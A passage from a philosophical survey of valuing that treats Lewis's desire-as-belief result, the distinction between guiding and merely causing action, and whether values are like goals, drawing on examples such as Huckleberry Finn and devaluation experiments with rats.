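Hájek and Pettit accept the derivation but reject its assumption that G remains the same proposition when Clara changes her mind. The sentence "I am tired" expresses a different proposition depending on who says it, and "good" might work similarly. On the subjectivist theory that G. E. Moore discussed, when Clara says that hiring Meane is good, she means that she approves of it. If her meaning depends on her state of mind, G may be a different proposition after the dean's remark than it was before. Her credence of 2/3 in the old proposition would then have no bearing on her desire.

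Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. Nearly any desire will match the person's credence in some proposition. If Clara desires Meane's appointment to degree 1/2, for example, her desire matches her credence that a fair coin will land heads, but the coin has nothing to do with whether hiring Meane is good. So anyone who gives this reply needs an independent reason to think that evaluative words shift in this way.

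There is a fairly good reason to think that which act is right can change with what the agent believes. Many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results, given the agent's own credences. Suppose a woman driving a patient to hospital hears on the radio about a crash ahead. The right route for her may then change, even though nothing on the roads has changed.

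The case for "good" is weaker. If Clara means that she approves of hiring Meane and a colleague means that he doesn't, they are not contradicting each other, yet they seem to disagree. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they are alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, which gives them something to argue about. They also concede that Hume was probably separating desires from beliefs about a world independent of those desires, and they think Lewis's result supports that separation. Their reply keeps an exact match between desire and a belief that is partly about the believer, whereas the anti-Humean thought that a belief about Meane and the department had moved Clara.

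### Whether Lewis stated the view fairly

Ruth Weintraub objected in 2007 that no sensible anti-Humean would accept Lewis's formulation of anti-Humeanism. Daskal (2010), in *Absolute value as belief*, agrees and offers another formulation, which he argues is safe from arguments like Lewis's. On their view, Lewis's proof refutes a thesis that anti-Humeans do not need to hold.

The simple thesis is too crude. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2016) gives an example in which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and may drown. Suppose someone is 95% confident that saving Ann would be good. On the simple thesis, saving Ann has a desirability of 0.95, and saving both has a desirability of at most 1. If losing both has a desirability of 0, that person should prefer saving Ann for certain to a gamble with a 94% chance of saving both and a 6% chance of losing both. Rationality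 surely doesn't require that preference. The example doesn't use invariance, so it counts against the simple thesis even if Lewis's proof fails.

However, Lewis also considered a version with many levels of goodness and gave a similar argument against it, so pointing out that the simple version is crude doesn't fully answer him. Williams thinks it is unhelpful to frame the debate around whether Lewis attacked a straw man. Anti-Humeans believe that desire and belief are connected in some interesting way, and the equation is the most natural first attempt to state that connection in decision theory. If the equation fails, they need a better one. Some expressivists do too, because they also equate the two states, holding that what people call a belief that something is good is really a desire.

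### Dropping invariance

Stefánsson and Bradley reject invariance. On the usual reading of Jeffrey's theory, desirability measures the value of news, and a person who is already sure that she will survive the day gets no news from hearing that she will. She might also pay a lot to make something true, but nothing once she knew it was already true. They find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they do not yet have.

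The formal version of this point depends on a tautology, such as "Meane gets the job or doesn't". Its desirability is an average over everything that might happen:

V(tautology) = V(A) × C(A) + V(not A) × C(not A).

Suppose Clara's V(A) is 0.8, her V(not A) is 0.2 and her C(A) is 1/2, which makes the desirability of the tautology 0.5. When she learns A, C(A) becomes 1, and V(A) must equal the desirability of the tautology. Jeffrey keeps that desirability at 0.5, because a tautology is never news. So V(A) falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and invariance is false.

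Lewis would instead hold the values of complete possibilities constant. He argued that a complete possibility, specified in every detail, includes the facts about what is good, so a person need not consult her own opinions about goodness when she assigns it a value. His example is a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. He says this would be good, but gives the case almost no credence. If the values of complete possibilities never change, V(A) remains 0.8 when Clara learns A, and the desirability of the tautology rises to 0.8.

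Stefánsson and Bradley reply that Lewis's argument depends on propositions about whether it is good that something is good. Someone can accept that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that there is a further fact about whether it would be good for rain to be good. They also say that the drop from 0.8 to 0.5 reflects only how the theory sets its scale, and that Clara still ranks the possible worlds in the same order.

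That defence of Jeffrey's scale is reasonable, but it is awkward for anyone who also wants to keep the thesis. If V(A) falls to 0.5, C(G) has to fall with it, but Clara should not become less confident that hiring Meane is good just because Meane got the job. Stefánsson and Bradley avoid this by agreeing with Hájek and Pettit that the content of goodness claims varies with the person's state of mind. Here "good" seems to mean something like "better than I already expected", which is not what anti-Humeans usually mean by it.

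Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, had presented the problem as a choice. The following three claims cannot all be true.

1. A person's desire for A always matches her belief that A is desirable.
2. Learning that A is true never changes her desire for A.
3. A and the proposition that A is desirable are sometimes correlated in her credences.

Humeans give up the first claim, but Bradley and List describe a model in which someone can give up the third instead. Each possible world pairs the physical facts with the evaluative facts, and a person's credence in that world is her credence in the physical facts multiplied by her credence in the evaluative facts. Learning a purely physical fact therefore does not change her evaluative beliefs. The thesis and invariance both hold if A is purely physical, the claim that A is good is purely evaluative, and she learns only physical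 facts. The dean's remark does not meet the last condition, because it mixes physical and evaluative information.

The model is consistent, but people often treat what happens as evidence about what is good. If Clara trusts her colleagues' judgement, learning that they chose Meane should make her more confident that Meane was a good choice. In cases like this, Bradley and List would give up the second claim. They argue that if A and G are correlated, it is unsurprising that learning A changes how someone evaluates A.

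Another way to avoid invariance is to measure desirability causally. Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about, not by what it would be evidence for. A letter from a cancer specialist, for example, is bad news, but it does not make anybody ill. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger version of Lewis's result and then argue that adopting a version of the causal theory is one way to avoid it. On a causal measure, learning A can change the value of A, so Lewis's proof does not work as it stands. Williams restores the proof by considering people who know the objective chances and match their credences to them, and he concludes that the causal theory is not an easy way to avoid the result. He would rather question whether every proposition can coherently be learned on its own. He doubts, for example, that anyone can learn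 something purely factual without any change in her views about what is good.

### Whether A and G are independent propositions

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, grants invariance but argues that the proof is still unsound. Lewis assumes that A and G are logically independent, so that all four rows of the table are possible. Campbell argues that the thesis itself rules this out.

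Let H be the proposition that something good obtains. It is trivially true that it would be good if something good obtained, so the thesis gives H a desirability of 1 and its negation a desirability of 0. Putting these figures into the formula for the tautology makes its desirability equal to C(H). If Clara learns A, the desirability of the tautology becomes C(H given A), and it also becomes equal to V(A). So V(A) = C(H given A), and by the thesis

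C(G) = C(H given A).

Clara's credence that hiring Meane would be good is therefore already conditional on A, that Meane gets the job. Conditioning on A again doesn't change it, so the equality that failed in the table now always holds.

This may be a good criticism of Lewis's proof, but it does little to rescue the thesis. Lewis had argued in 1976, in work on "if" sentences, that no systematic rule can take any two propositions and produce a third whose credence always equals the conditional credence of one given the other. If he was right, no proposition can be what Campbell says G must be. Campbell acknowledges the problem, but replies that this is a different argument from the one he set out to refute and that its conclusion is disputed. So he has shown at most that Lewis's proof doesn't refute the thesis, and the 1976 argument may still do so.

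### Desire as expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes an equation that is consistent with decision theory. A rational person desires something to the degree that she expects goodness from it:

V(A) = the sum, over every level i, of i × C(the world is good to degree i, given A).

Suppose Clara thinks that if Meane gets the job, there is a 60% chance that things will turn out good to degree 5 and a 40% chance that they will be good to degree 10. Then she should desire that Meane get the job to degree (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 10) = 7. The dean's remark is not a problem here, because it doesn't change her credences about what follows if Meane gets the job. Goodness can have any number of levels, so on this equation, saving both friends can also be much more desirable than saving one.

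Stefánsson and Bradley point out that the equation is little more than Jeffrey's own formula with the possibilities sorted by how good they are, which is why Broome thinks everyone can accept it. Humeans and anti-Humeans can still disagree about what ultimately makes one world better than another, including whether people's desires do. Williams thinks anti-Humeans will probably want more, because the equation connects desire with beliefs about complete outcomes, but they also hoped to explain how believing that giving this money to charity is good could move someone to give it.

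Lewis's result therefore threatens only the claim that the strength of a desire always matches the strength of a single belief about goodness. The first of the four conditions doesn't require this match, since it doesn't specify how strong a person's motivation must be. Smith's internalism doesn't require an exact match either. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that many Humeans could accept even the desire-as-belief thesis as a requirement of rationality, so refuting it does not vindicate Hume. Lewis's result gives no reason to doubt that Clara's belief about Meane could produce a desire to vote for Meane, even if the strength of that desire doesn't exactly match her confidence.

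## Guiding action as opposed to merely causing it

If Clara's belief about Meane produces a desire, and the desire produces a vote, then her belief is one of the causes of her vote. The second of the four conditions is met only if the belief also guided her. A person guided by a value acts in light of something she takes to count in favour of acting that way. A state can cause someone to act without guiding her in this way.

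### Moved but not guided

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagines being in a strange state that makes him try to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news, or anything else. Quinn says that the state may causally explain why he turns on a particular radio, but that it doesn't give him even a weak reason to do so.

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, describe the man's behaviour as sensitive to his beliefs, unlike a reflex. He goes into a room because he believes there is a radio in it, and he stays out if he believes that someone has wired the radio to explosives. So the state combines with his beliefs just as a desire would, and any theory that defines desire by this role implies that he wants radios to be on. But if he asked himself why he was turning them on, he would find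 nothing to be said for it. He would even have to infer from his own behaviour that he had the disposition. His state meets the condition of motivating by itself about as well as any state could, so that condition is not enough for guidance.

Smithies and Weiss think the man lacks a desire because he is not disposed to feel drawn to turning radios on. On their view, feeling attracted to something gives a person at least some reason to pursue it. Two cases in Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) make this hard to accept. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The mother may well feel a strong pull, but Watson denies that she places even a slight value on drowning the child that other considerations then outweigh. If the urge gives her a reason to do anything, it is a reason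 to get rid of the urge, for example by taking a tranquilliser.

Someone can be estranged from a lasting desire in the same way. Watson compares two men who give up sex. One decides that celibacy would be the most fulfilling life for him, but he sees some value in sex and regards giving it up as a loss. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and that he loses nothing by giving up sex. Their desires could be equally strong and lasting, but on Watson's account they differ in where they come from and how they fit with each man's other aims.

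In Watson's terms, a person's valuational system is the set of considerations that lead to her all-things-considered judgements about what to do, and her motivational system is whatever actually moves her. The two must overlap a good deal, because if a supposed value never inclined her to act, that would be evidence that she didn't hold it. But they can differ, and a person whose own motives stop her from doing what she values is, in Watson's sense, unfree.

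### Seeing something good in the act

The oldest account of what guidance adds to mere causation, called the guise of the good, is that the agent sees something good in what she does. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, finds versions of it in Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant. Anscombe's version, in *Intention*, begins with someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. Others can ask him what good it is, and they won't understand why he wants it until he says what seems desirable about it.

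If this is a claim about all desires, it implies that Watson's mother sees something good in drowning her child, which contradicts his description of her. A narrower version covers only actions that people do for reasons, and it can explain her case. Since she sees nothing good in the act, her urge can push her to do it but cannot guide her. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, points out that this narrower version requires the good to guide the agent through her awareness of it. Otherwise it would guide her only blindly, as a bowl guides a marble to the bottom.

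Boswell begins with a real case. A man called Dave was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming, and it struck him that he should kneel in front of it. He did. The car stopped just short of him, and when the driver demanded to know what he was doing, Dave said he didn't know, and about 25 years later he still didn't. Unlike the man with the radios, Dave had a thought in favour of his action, namely that he should do it, but he could see no point in it.

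Kieran Setiya uses a similar case against the guise of the good. Suppose a woman drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles. This makes no sense, even when we learn that she thinks her love of Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee. Boswell replies that she needs to have a particular kind of good in mind. If she thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, she has a peculiar theory of honour, but we can see what she is trying to do.

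Boswell then considers an objection about a miser who judges that paying his employees bonuses would be charitable. The idea leaves him cold, so according to the objection he sees no sense in paying them. A defender of the theory can reply that the miser merely assents to the judgement and doesn't really see the value of charity. That may be right, but if the only evidence for it is that the idea leaves him cold, the reply protects the theory by definition.

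Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, denies that wanting something involves judging it good. Small children want things long before they learn the concept of being worth wanting. A defender might answer that a desire presents its object as good without using the concept, much as a belief presents its content as true. Velleman replies that daydreams also present their contents as true, yet they are not judgements. Belief is a judgement because people regulate their beliefs in ways designed to get the truth right, for instance by giving them up when the evidence goes against them. Desire has no similar aim of being right about what is good. It aims only at what is attainable, which is why someone can wish that she had been born in another century but can't, in Velleman's sense, desire it. He concludes that, from the agent's point of view, a desire by itself does no more to justify an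 action than a fantasy does.

Velleman also argues that people can act for reasons without seeing any good in what they do. A man in despair after a terrible disappointment draws the shades and smashes some crockery. He does it because it is worthless, and worthless acts make sense to him in his despair. He isn't trying to feel better, and if smashing things seemed good for someone in his condition, he would make a point of not doing it. Velleman's other example is Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who resolves that evil shall be his good. Anscombe had suggested that the good Satan sees in this might be his own liberty in refusing to submit. Velleman objects that this turns Satan into someone who loves liberty and is no longer satanic.

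Some defenders answer that examples cannot settle the matter. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good*, several of them regard the guise of the good as a claim about the concept of action, not about psychology. This doesn't help much, because a single possible case would refute a conceptual claim, as with judgement internalism. A better reply is to question how the example is described. The man may be venting his despair and not acting for a reason at all. Rosalind Hursthouse has argued that many acts are like this, as when a woman in a fit of hatred scratches out the eyes in a photograph. Or the man may see smashing the plates as fitting, which would be something in its favour.

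Velleman's view is close to this last suggestion, since he says the man still cares about doing what makes sense. Alex Gregory reads him as accepting something like the guise of reasons, the view that people want to act only in ways they believe they have reason to. So the despairing man may show that "good" is too narrow a word, but he is still quite unlike the man with the radios.

Setiya's position undermines more of the thesis. He thinks people can act intentionally without believing that there is anything good about what they do, a view that Wright (2020) explains and then argues against in *No Sympathy for the Devil*. On Setiya's view, acting for a reason requires a belief about what explains the action, not about what justifies it. But if Quinn's man learned all about the state that makes him turn on radios, he would know what explains his action and still find it pointless.

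### Weakness of will

On Scanlon's and Scheffler's accounts of valuing, being guided means treating things as reasons, which need not involve thinking of anything as good. When Ruth is deciding what to tell the buyer, she treats his not knowing about the crack as a reason to speak up. Quinn's man sees no reason to turn on a radio, and Watson's mother sees no reason to drown her child.

People don't always act on the reasons they have weighed. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), Davidson imagines getting comfortable in bed and remembering that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, one night won't matter, and getting up may spoil his sleep. He concludes that it would be better, all things considered, to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. The example is useful because people usually associate weakness of will with giving in to pleasure, whereas here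 the more pleasant option is the one he judges better.

Davidson wanted to reconcile cases like this with the idea that people do what they judge best. He distinguished the judgement that staying in bed is better in the light of all the person's reasons from the outright judgement that it is better. The weak-willed person makes the first judgement but fails to move on to the second, the one tied to action. Many philosophers doubt that this covers every case, because people seem able to say "this is simply the worse thing to do" while they are doing it.

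Watson's explanation is simpler. How strongly someone wants a thing may not match how highly she ranks it. He admits that this doesn't distinguish weakness from compulsion, since a kleptomaniac's desires are also independent of her judgement. But his cases suggest one difference between Davidson's man and the mother. The man counted clean teeth as a reason to get up, though not a strong enough one, so when he gets up he is still acting on something he regards as a reason. If the mother acted on her urge, she wouldn't be acting on anything she had counted as a reason.

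A value can therefore guide a person's judgement without guiding her actions. Suppose Ruth decides that she has to mention the crack but then says nothing as the buyer counts out the money. Valuing honesty shaped her decision but not her behaviour. It would be harsh to conclude from one lapse that she doesn't value honesty. If she kept quiet every time, Watson's point about overlap would apply, and we could reasonably doubt that she valued honesty at all.

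### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes what everyone around him has taught him, that helping Jim amounts to stealing from the woman who owns him. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. Two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck finds he can't tell them the truth. He says the man is white and tricks them into thinking there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and was too weak to do right.

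Jonathan Bennett read this as a conflict between a bad morality and natural sympathy. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), thinks the word "sympathy" leaves out too much. Over weeks of talking with Jim about his hopes and fears, Huck has come to see him as a person much like himself, although he has never concluded that Jim ought to be free. When the moment comes, his reluctance is a response to what he has noticed. For Arpaly, this makes his action praiseworthy and not just lucky, because he is moved by what makes it right.

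If Arpaly is right, a value can guide someone who treats nothing connected with it as a reason when he deliberates. When Huck deliberates, he finds reasons only against helping Jim. The case is also a problem for Watson, who identifies a person's values with the ends and principles that, in a cool and honest moment, she would say define a good and defensible life. In such a moment, Huck would probably cite his duty to Jim's owner. Watson does make room for attitudes that people have merely absorbed, such as those of a man who still recoils from divorce although he sees no justification for staying married. But Huck thinks that the rule against helping Jim *is* justified, so Watson's test includes the rule among Huck's values and leaves out his concern for Jim.

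By thinking harder, Huck could find reasons for his reluctance, including Jim's kindness to him, Jim's trust, and what would happen to Jim if the men took him. He is responding to these things even though he fails to count them as reasons. Quinn's man would find no reasons for his urge to turn on a radio, so a sceptic would be wrong to say that Huck is just squeamish and that his reluctance is no more guidance than that urge. A defender of the guise of the good can even cite Huck in support, since he may see something good in protecting his friend while judging it wrong overall.

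Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have a more general argument that guidance can't depend on deliberation. People deliberate for reasons too, as when Ruth stops to think because the sale matters. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, she would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end.

### Standards of success and identification

If guiding an act means setting a standard that the act can meet or fail to meet, then Quinn's man is guided as much as Anscombe's shopper and Ruth are. The shopper went wrong by the standard of his list, and Ruth falls short of her own standard if she keeps quiet. Quinn's man also has a standard in this sense, as does a thermostat. If the knob comes off in his hand and the radio stays silent, he has failed, and he will try again.

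Velleman makes a related point about lists. Someone who has bought a lottery ticket may write a list of things to buy just for the excitement. If she never buys the yacht on her list, she hasn't made a mistake. Similarly, drowning the child would satisfy the mother's urge, but it would not be a success for the mother. A standard guides a person only if she somehow accepts it, so this account is incomplete without one of the others.

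Harry Frankfurt proposed that a motive is truly a person's own when she identifies with it, meaning that she wants it to be the one that moves her. Watson objects that this only adds another desire to the struggle. She may not care whether the new desire wins, any more than she cares about the first one, and adding a still higher desire won't help. Frankfurt says that a decisive commitment ends the series, but Watson thinks that this is either arbitrary or an appeal to something other than levels of desire. He adds that people deciding what to do don't usually start with their desires. Ruth, for example, asks whether to tell the buyer, not which of her motives she would like to act on.

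Frankfurt's willing addict is also a good counterexample to explaining guidance as identification. He is glad of his addiction and wants the craving to move him, but it would make him take the drug whether he endorsed it or not, so his endorsement need not be guiding anything. Huck's case shows that guidance does not require identification either, because he regards the concern that guides him as a weakness.

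### Whether guidance is a causal notion

If the natural sciences are to study values, it matters whether these accounts can be put in causal terms. Guiding action does seem to involve causation. Suppose Ruth has two reasons to mention the crack, her concern for honesty and her fear of a lawsuit, but acts on only one. Davidson argued in 1963 that the natural way to identify that reason is as the one that caused her to speak.

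Davidson also showed that causation isn't enough for acting for a reason. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man below him on the rope, and knows that he could be rid of it by letting go. The thought horrifies him so much that his hands shake and he loses his grip. His desire and belief cause the movement they give him reason to make, but he doesn't let go for that reason. They would have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say what the right way is.

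Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, thinks the causal picture is wrong from the start. A plant sends its roots deeper in a drought, but not in the light of the fact that the soil is dry. A woman who walks to Covent Garden because there is a tube station there does act in the light of a fact, and her walking for that reason, rather than the walking itself, reveals her belief. Hunter compares believing something to being in a place, which gives a person opportunities to act but no new powers. He accepts that rational beings are wholly natural, but doubts that anyone can define rationality in terms of states that can be understood without it. The example of the walker doesn't establish this, because walking for a reason could still be one special way in which a belief causes walking. Hunter also needs a non-causal answer to Davidson's question about Ruth's two reasons.

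Even if Hunter is right, a naturalist may not need to give up the second condition. The sentence "Ruth takes the buyer's ignorance to be a reason" uses a normative word only to describe how Ruth sees things, just as an anthropologist can report that a village fears witches without believing in any. But anyone who says "Ruth responds correctly to a reason" agrees that there is such a reason. A naturalistic account of the role has to avoid claims like this one, and guidance doesn't seem to require them. Imagine a boy from an abolitionist family who judges that he ought to hide a fugitive, but can't bring himself to do it because of a contempt for black people that he has never admitted to. His contempt guides him in much the way that Huck's concern guides Huck. So we can say that Huck's concern guided him without assuming that Jim really matters, although Arpaly's praise for Huck depends on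 that assumption.

We still need to explain, without using normative terms, what it is to take something as a reason, including for people like Huck who would deny that they do. Ebling (2024), in *Presentations of Value*, argues that some mental states have evaluative content that can't be analysed away, and that many of these states come from processes below the level of reasoning. Huck could then represent Jim as mattering without judging that he does. But this doesn't explain what makes content evaluative, and someone could claim that Quinn's man represents silent radios as things to be turned on.

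A more causal approach would look at how many other things a state is connected to. The state in Quinn's man responds to whether a radio is off and to very little else, whereas Huck's concern affects what he notices, what he regrets and how inventively he lies. If the man also mourned broken radios, saved up for better ones and was ashamed of having neglected one, many people would start to say that he cares about radios. Quinn's defenders would answer that none of this gives him any idea of what is good about a radio being on. If they are right, the causal description is still incomplete, but it leaves out how radios seem to him, not whether they are worth turning on.

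## How far values are like goals

Quinn's man keeps trying until the radio is on, as if having it on were one of his goals. The third of the four conditions is that a value is like a goal. This condition looks the easiest to state in scientific terms, since even simple machines and single cells seem to pursue goals.

### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel described two signs of goal-directed behaviour. Behaviour is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, when something pushes it off course. It is plastic if the system can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. A woodpecker hunting for grubs shows both signs, because it moves to another branch when the first is empty and tries another angle when a knot is in the way. *Valuation* also describes the two signs in the language of dynamical systems. The end state is an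 attractor, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin. The system can recover from bigger disturbances when the basin is larger.

A thermostat set to 20°C is persistent. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat runs the heating for longer. But it has very little plasticity, because it can only switch the boiler on and off. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps sending the same signal.

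The bacterium *E. coli* is a somewhat better example of goal-directed behaviour. It swims in a straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Its receptors register whether the concentration of sugar is rising or falling as it swims, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. It therefore drifts towards the sugar from any starting point, and does so again if a current carries it away. It needs no map of its surroundings or representation of sugar. Its goal is harder to identify. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. If we judge only by persistence and plasticity, its goal is to have certain molecules on its receptors, not to feed or survive.

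The regulation of body temperature is much more plastic. A person who is too cold shivers, the blood vessels in her skin narrow, and she puts on a coat. In a fever, her body regulates toward a higher temperature, so she may shiver under three blankets even though her temperature is already 38°C. By Nagel's two signs, her body now has the goal of reaching 39°C, but she wants her temperature to come down and takes an aspirin.

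### Bedau's argument that goals involve value

A marble in a bowl is also persistent and plastic. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if someone flicks it, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. He argues that no purely causal description of a system can solve it, however complicated.

Nagel hoped to exclude the marble by requiring that several independent variables govern a goal-directed system. Bedau replies with a series of pendulums. A pendulum on a rubber band depends on two such variables, gravity and the air temperature, which changes the length of the band. If the requirement is two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet meets it. If the two must also be coordinated, the requirement excludes a real goal-directed system. In mammals, the kidneys remove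 water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and together they keep the level near 90%, but each responds only to the blood and not to the other. Requiring the causal connections to be complex and indirect doesn't help. Someone could power the pendulum's magnet from a distant waterfall and let the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge control the length of its rubber band, and the pendulum would still have no goal.

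Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom need not be good for anything. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance contains a marble-like object in a bowl-like cavity. The object moves just as the marble does, but its movement benefits the animal, and the organ is part of a goal-directed system. In Bedau's sense of "good", a thing can be good only for something with interests of its own. Water is good for a plant because a plant can be better or worse off, but it is not good for the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex would disappear without it.

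The example is persuasive, but besides having interests, the animal has parts that detect a loss of balance and correct it, which the bowl lacks. *Valuation* suggests that this kind of feedback, in which parts work together to reach an end, distinguishes goal-directed systems from the ball in the bowl. However, feedback can exist without a goal. On a rocky planet with oceans and volcanoes, a warmer climate speeds up the weathering of rock, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and cools the planet again. This could keep a lifeless planet mild for many millions of years, but it would be odd to call a mild climate the planet's goal. A defender of the feedback account can reply that nothing organised the planet's parts towards that end, but then we would need to know what counts as being organised towards an end.

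One popular answer is historical. Engineers designed the thermostat to correct the temperature, and natural selection preserved the bacterium's receptors because they led its ancestors to food. Nothing similar happened to the rocks. This answer separates the cases without mentioning anyone's good. In a 1991 paper, Bedau objected that natural selection could also act on clay crystals, which grow, break up and pass on flaws in their structure, although nothing about them is for the sake of anything. But his own view also has difficult cases, such as a man who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass on his lawn. He has a goal, even if the counting makes him miserable and benefits nobody else.

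If Bedau is right, a definition of being valuable in terms of goals is circular. A thing would be valuable if it served a goal, and a system would have a goal only if its behaviour were valuable to something. Bedau doesn't think this circle would be vicious, because two concepts can explain each other and still be informative. Lewis's detective also introduced X, Y and Z together, but he connected them to a murder and a bomb, which his listeners already understood. A definition of value and goals would need a similar connection to things outside the circle.

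Defining valuing by goals is not circular, because Bedau's plant has interests but does not value anything. The definition would still depend on claims about what is good for the valuer, which a naturalist would presumably prefer to leave out. The best way to avoid this is to use a narrower notion of a goal, in which a person has some idea of what she is trying to achieve and acts because she expects the act to achieve it. Psychologists can test for goals of this kind without deciding what is good for anyone.

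### Goal-directed actions and habits

A rat that presses a lever for food may press in order to get the food, or past rewards may simply have strengthened its tendency to press whenever the lever is there. As long as the rat likes the food, it behaves the same way in either case. Adams and Dickinson (1981) separated the two possibilities in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* by making the food unattractive.

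Adams and Dickinson let hungry rats press a lever to earn one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. The usual way to create an aversion is to let a rat eat the food and then inject the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer delivered anything, and the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

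The control rats had also acquired an aversion, which later tests confirmed was about as strong, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference. It was just as important that the lever delivered no food during the test. If it had, the rats could have learned directly that pressing now led to something disgusting. Instead, they seem to have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is nasty. *Actions and Habits* (2018) turns the idea into two criteria: an action is goal-directed if it depends on a desire for the outcome and on a belief that the action causes it.

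More training can change the result. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reproduces data from a study in which animals earned either 120 or 360 rewards before the devaluation. After 120 rewards, devaluation clearly reduced pressing at the start of the test, but after 360 it made little difference. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit. The surroundings trigger it, and the rat keeps pressing for food that it would refuse to eat.

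Repetition alone does not always produce a habit. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) describes rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, devaluing the food still made them press less, which showed that they had not formed a habit. About half of the tones had brought them no food. When Bouton's group arranged for every tone to bring at least one reward, with the same total number of rewards, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to their actions once they can count on the result. He also reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can restore goal-directed behaviour, so the habit seems to suppress the earlier learning without erasing it.

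Pérez and Dickinson, in *A theory of actions and habits*, instead propose that goal-directed control depends on how closely the rate of reward follows the rate of pressing, and that a separate habit system also contributes to the response. A single response can then be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. An animal can also be goal-directed in one behavior and habitual in another. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* found that after long training, devaluation no longer affected how much mice pressed a lever, but it still affected how often they licked and checked for the reward.

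An animal may have to discover that it no longer likes its goal. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. They then made all the rats ill. Before the test, half the rats tasted the sugar water again and the others drank plain water. Tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action but not the second. The researchers conclude that the first action depends on the value the rat has learned from experience to place on the sugar water, while cues associated with the reward affect the second more directly.

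Researchers have had difficulty showing that training turns people's goal-directed actions into habits. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported that people with three days of training kept pressing a key for a snack even after eating their fill of it, whereas people with one day of training pressed less. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) note that three later studies failed to reproduce this. In their own experiment, they rewarded 107 students with money and then turned one of the two outcomes into a loss. Three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day, and most students in both groups adjusted their behaviour. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think many of the apparent habits in earlier studies were goal-directed, because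 people who seemed to have had enough of a snack may still have wanted to take it home.

Ruth's honesty could be a habit in this sense. If she stopped caring about honesty and still told every buyer about every fault, her conduct would no longer show that she valued it. But the devaluation test is easy to misapply to final valuing. If a researcher convinced Ruth that honest sellers lose money and get no thanks, and she still mentioned the crack, she would look like an overtrained rat because devaluing the results hadn't changed her behaviour. But those results were never her goal. A better test is to change the situation so that her usual behaviour no longer counts as honest. If the buyer spoke little English, a seller acting from habit would recite her usual sentence, whereas Ruth would point to the crack or draw him a picture.

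### Honesty and the five lies

Many goals can be completed. A climber who reaches the summit has achieved what she set out to do, but Ruth can't finish being honest, however many cars she sells. Friendship can't be completed either. Setiya's *Midlife* (2017) makes a similar distinction between activities. Walking home is complete when you get home, but going for a walk has no such end point.

This difference doesn't show that values are unlike goals, because some goals are to maintain something. The body never finishes regulating its temperature, and it succeeds for as long as the temperature stays within limits. Keeping a garden path free of weeds and looking after one's health are goals of the same kind.

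Honesty is harder to describe as a goal of maintenance. Suppose Ruth learns that if she tells one lie, five other people won't tell the similar lies they are planning. If her goal were to keep the number of lies down, she should lie, but many people who value honesty would refuse. In *Consequentialism* (1991), Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. Promoting honesty means doing whatever leads to the most honesty overall, while honouring it means being honest oneself, even if that leads to less honesty overall. Pettit, a consequentialist, thinks people ought to promote values, so he doesn't use the distinction to defend a refusal to lie. But the condition is about what valuing is like, and a person who refuses may value honesty as much as anyone does.

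One reply is that she has a goal of conduct. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, who wrote about this distinction in the early 1990s, express the difference by where the person appears in the aim:

- Ruth is to ensure that nobody lies.
- Ruth is to ensure that Ruth does not lie.

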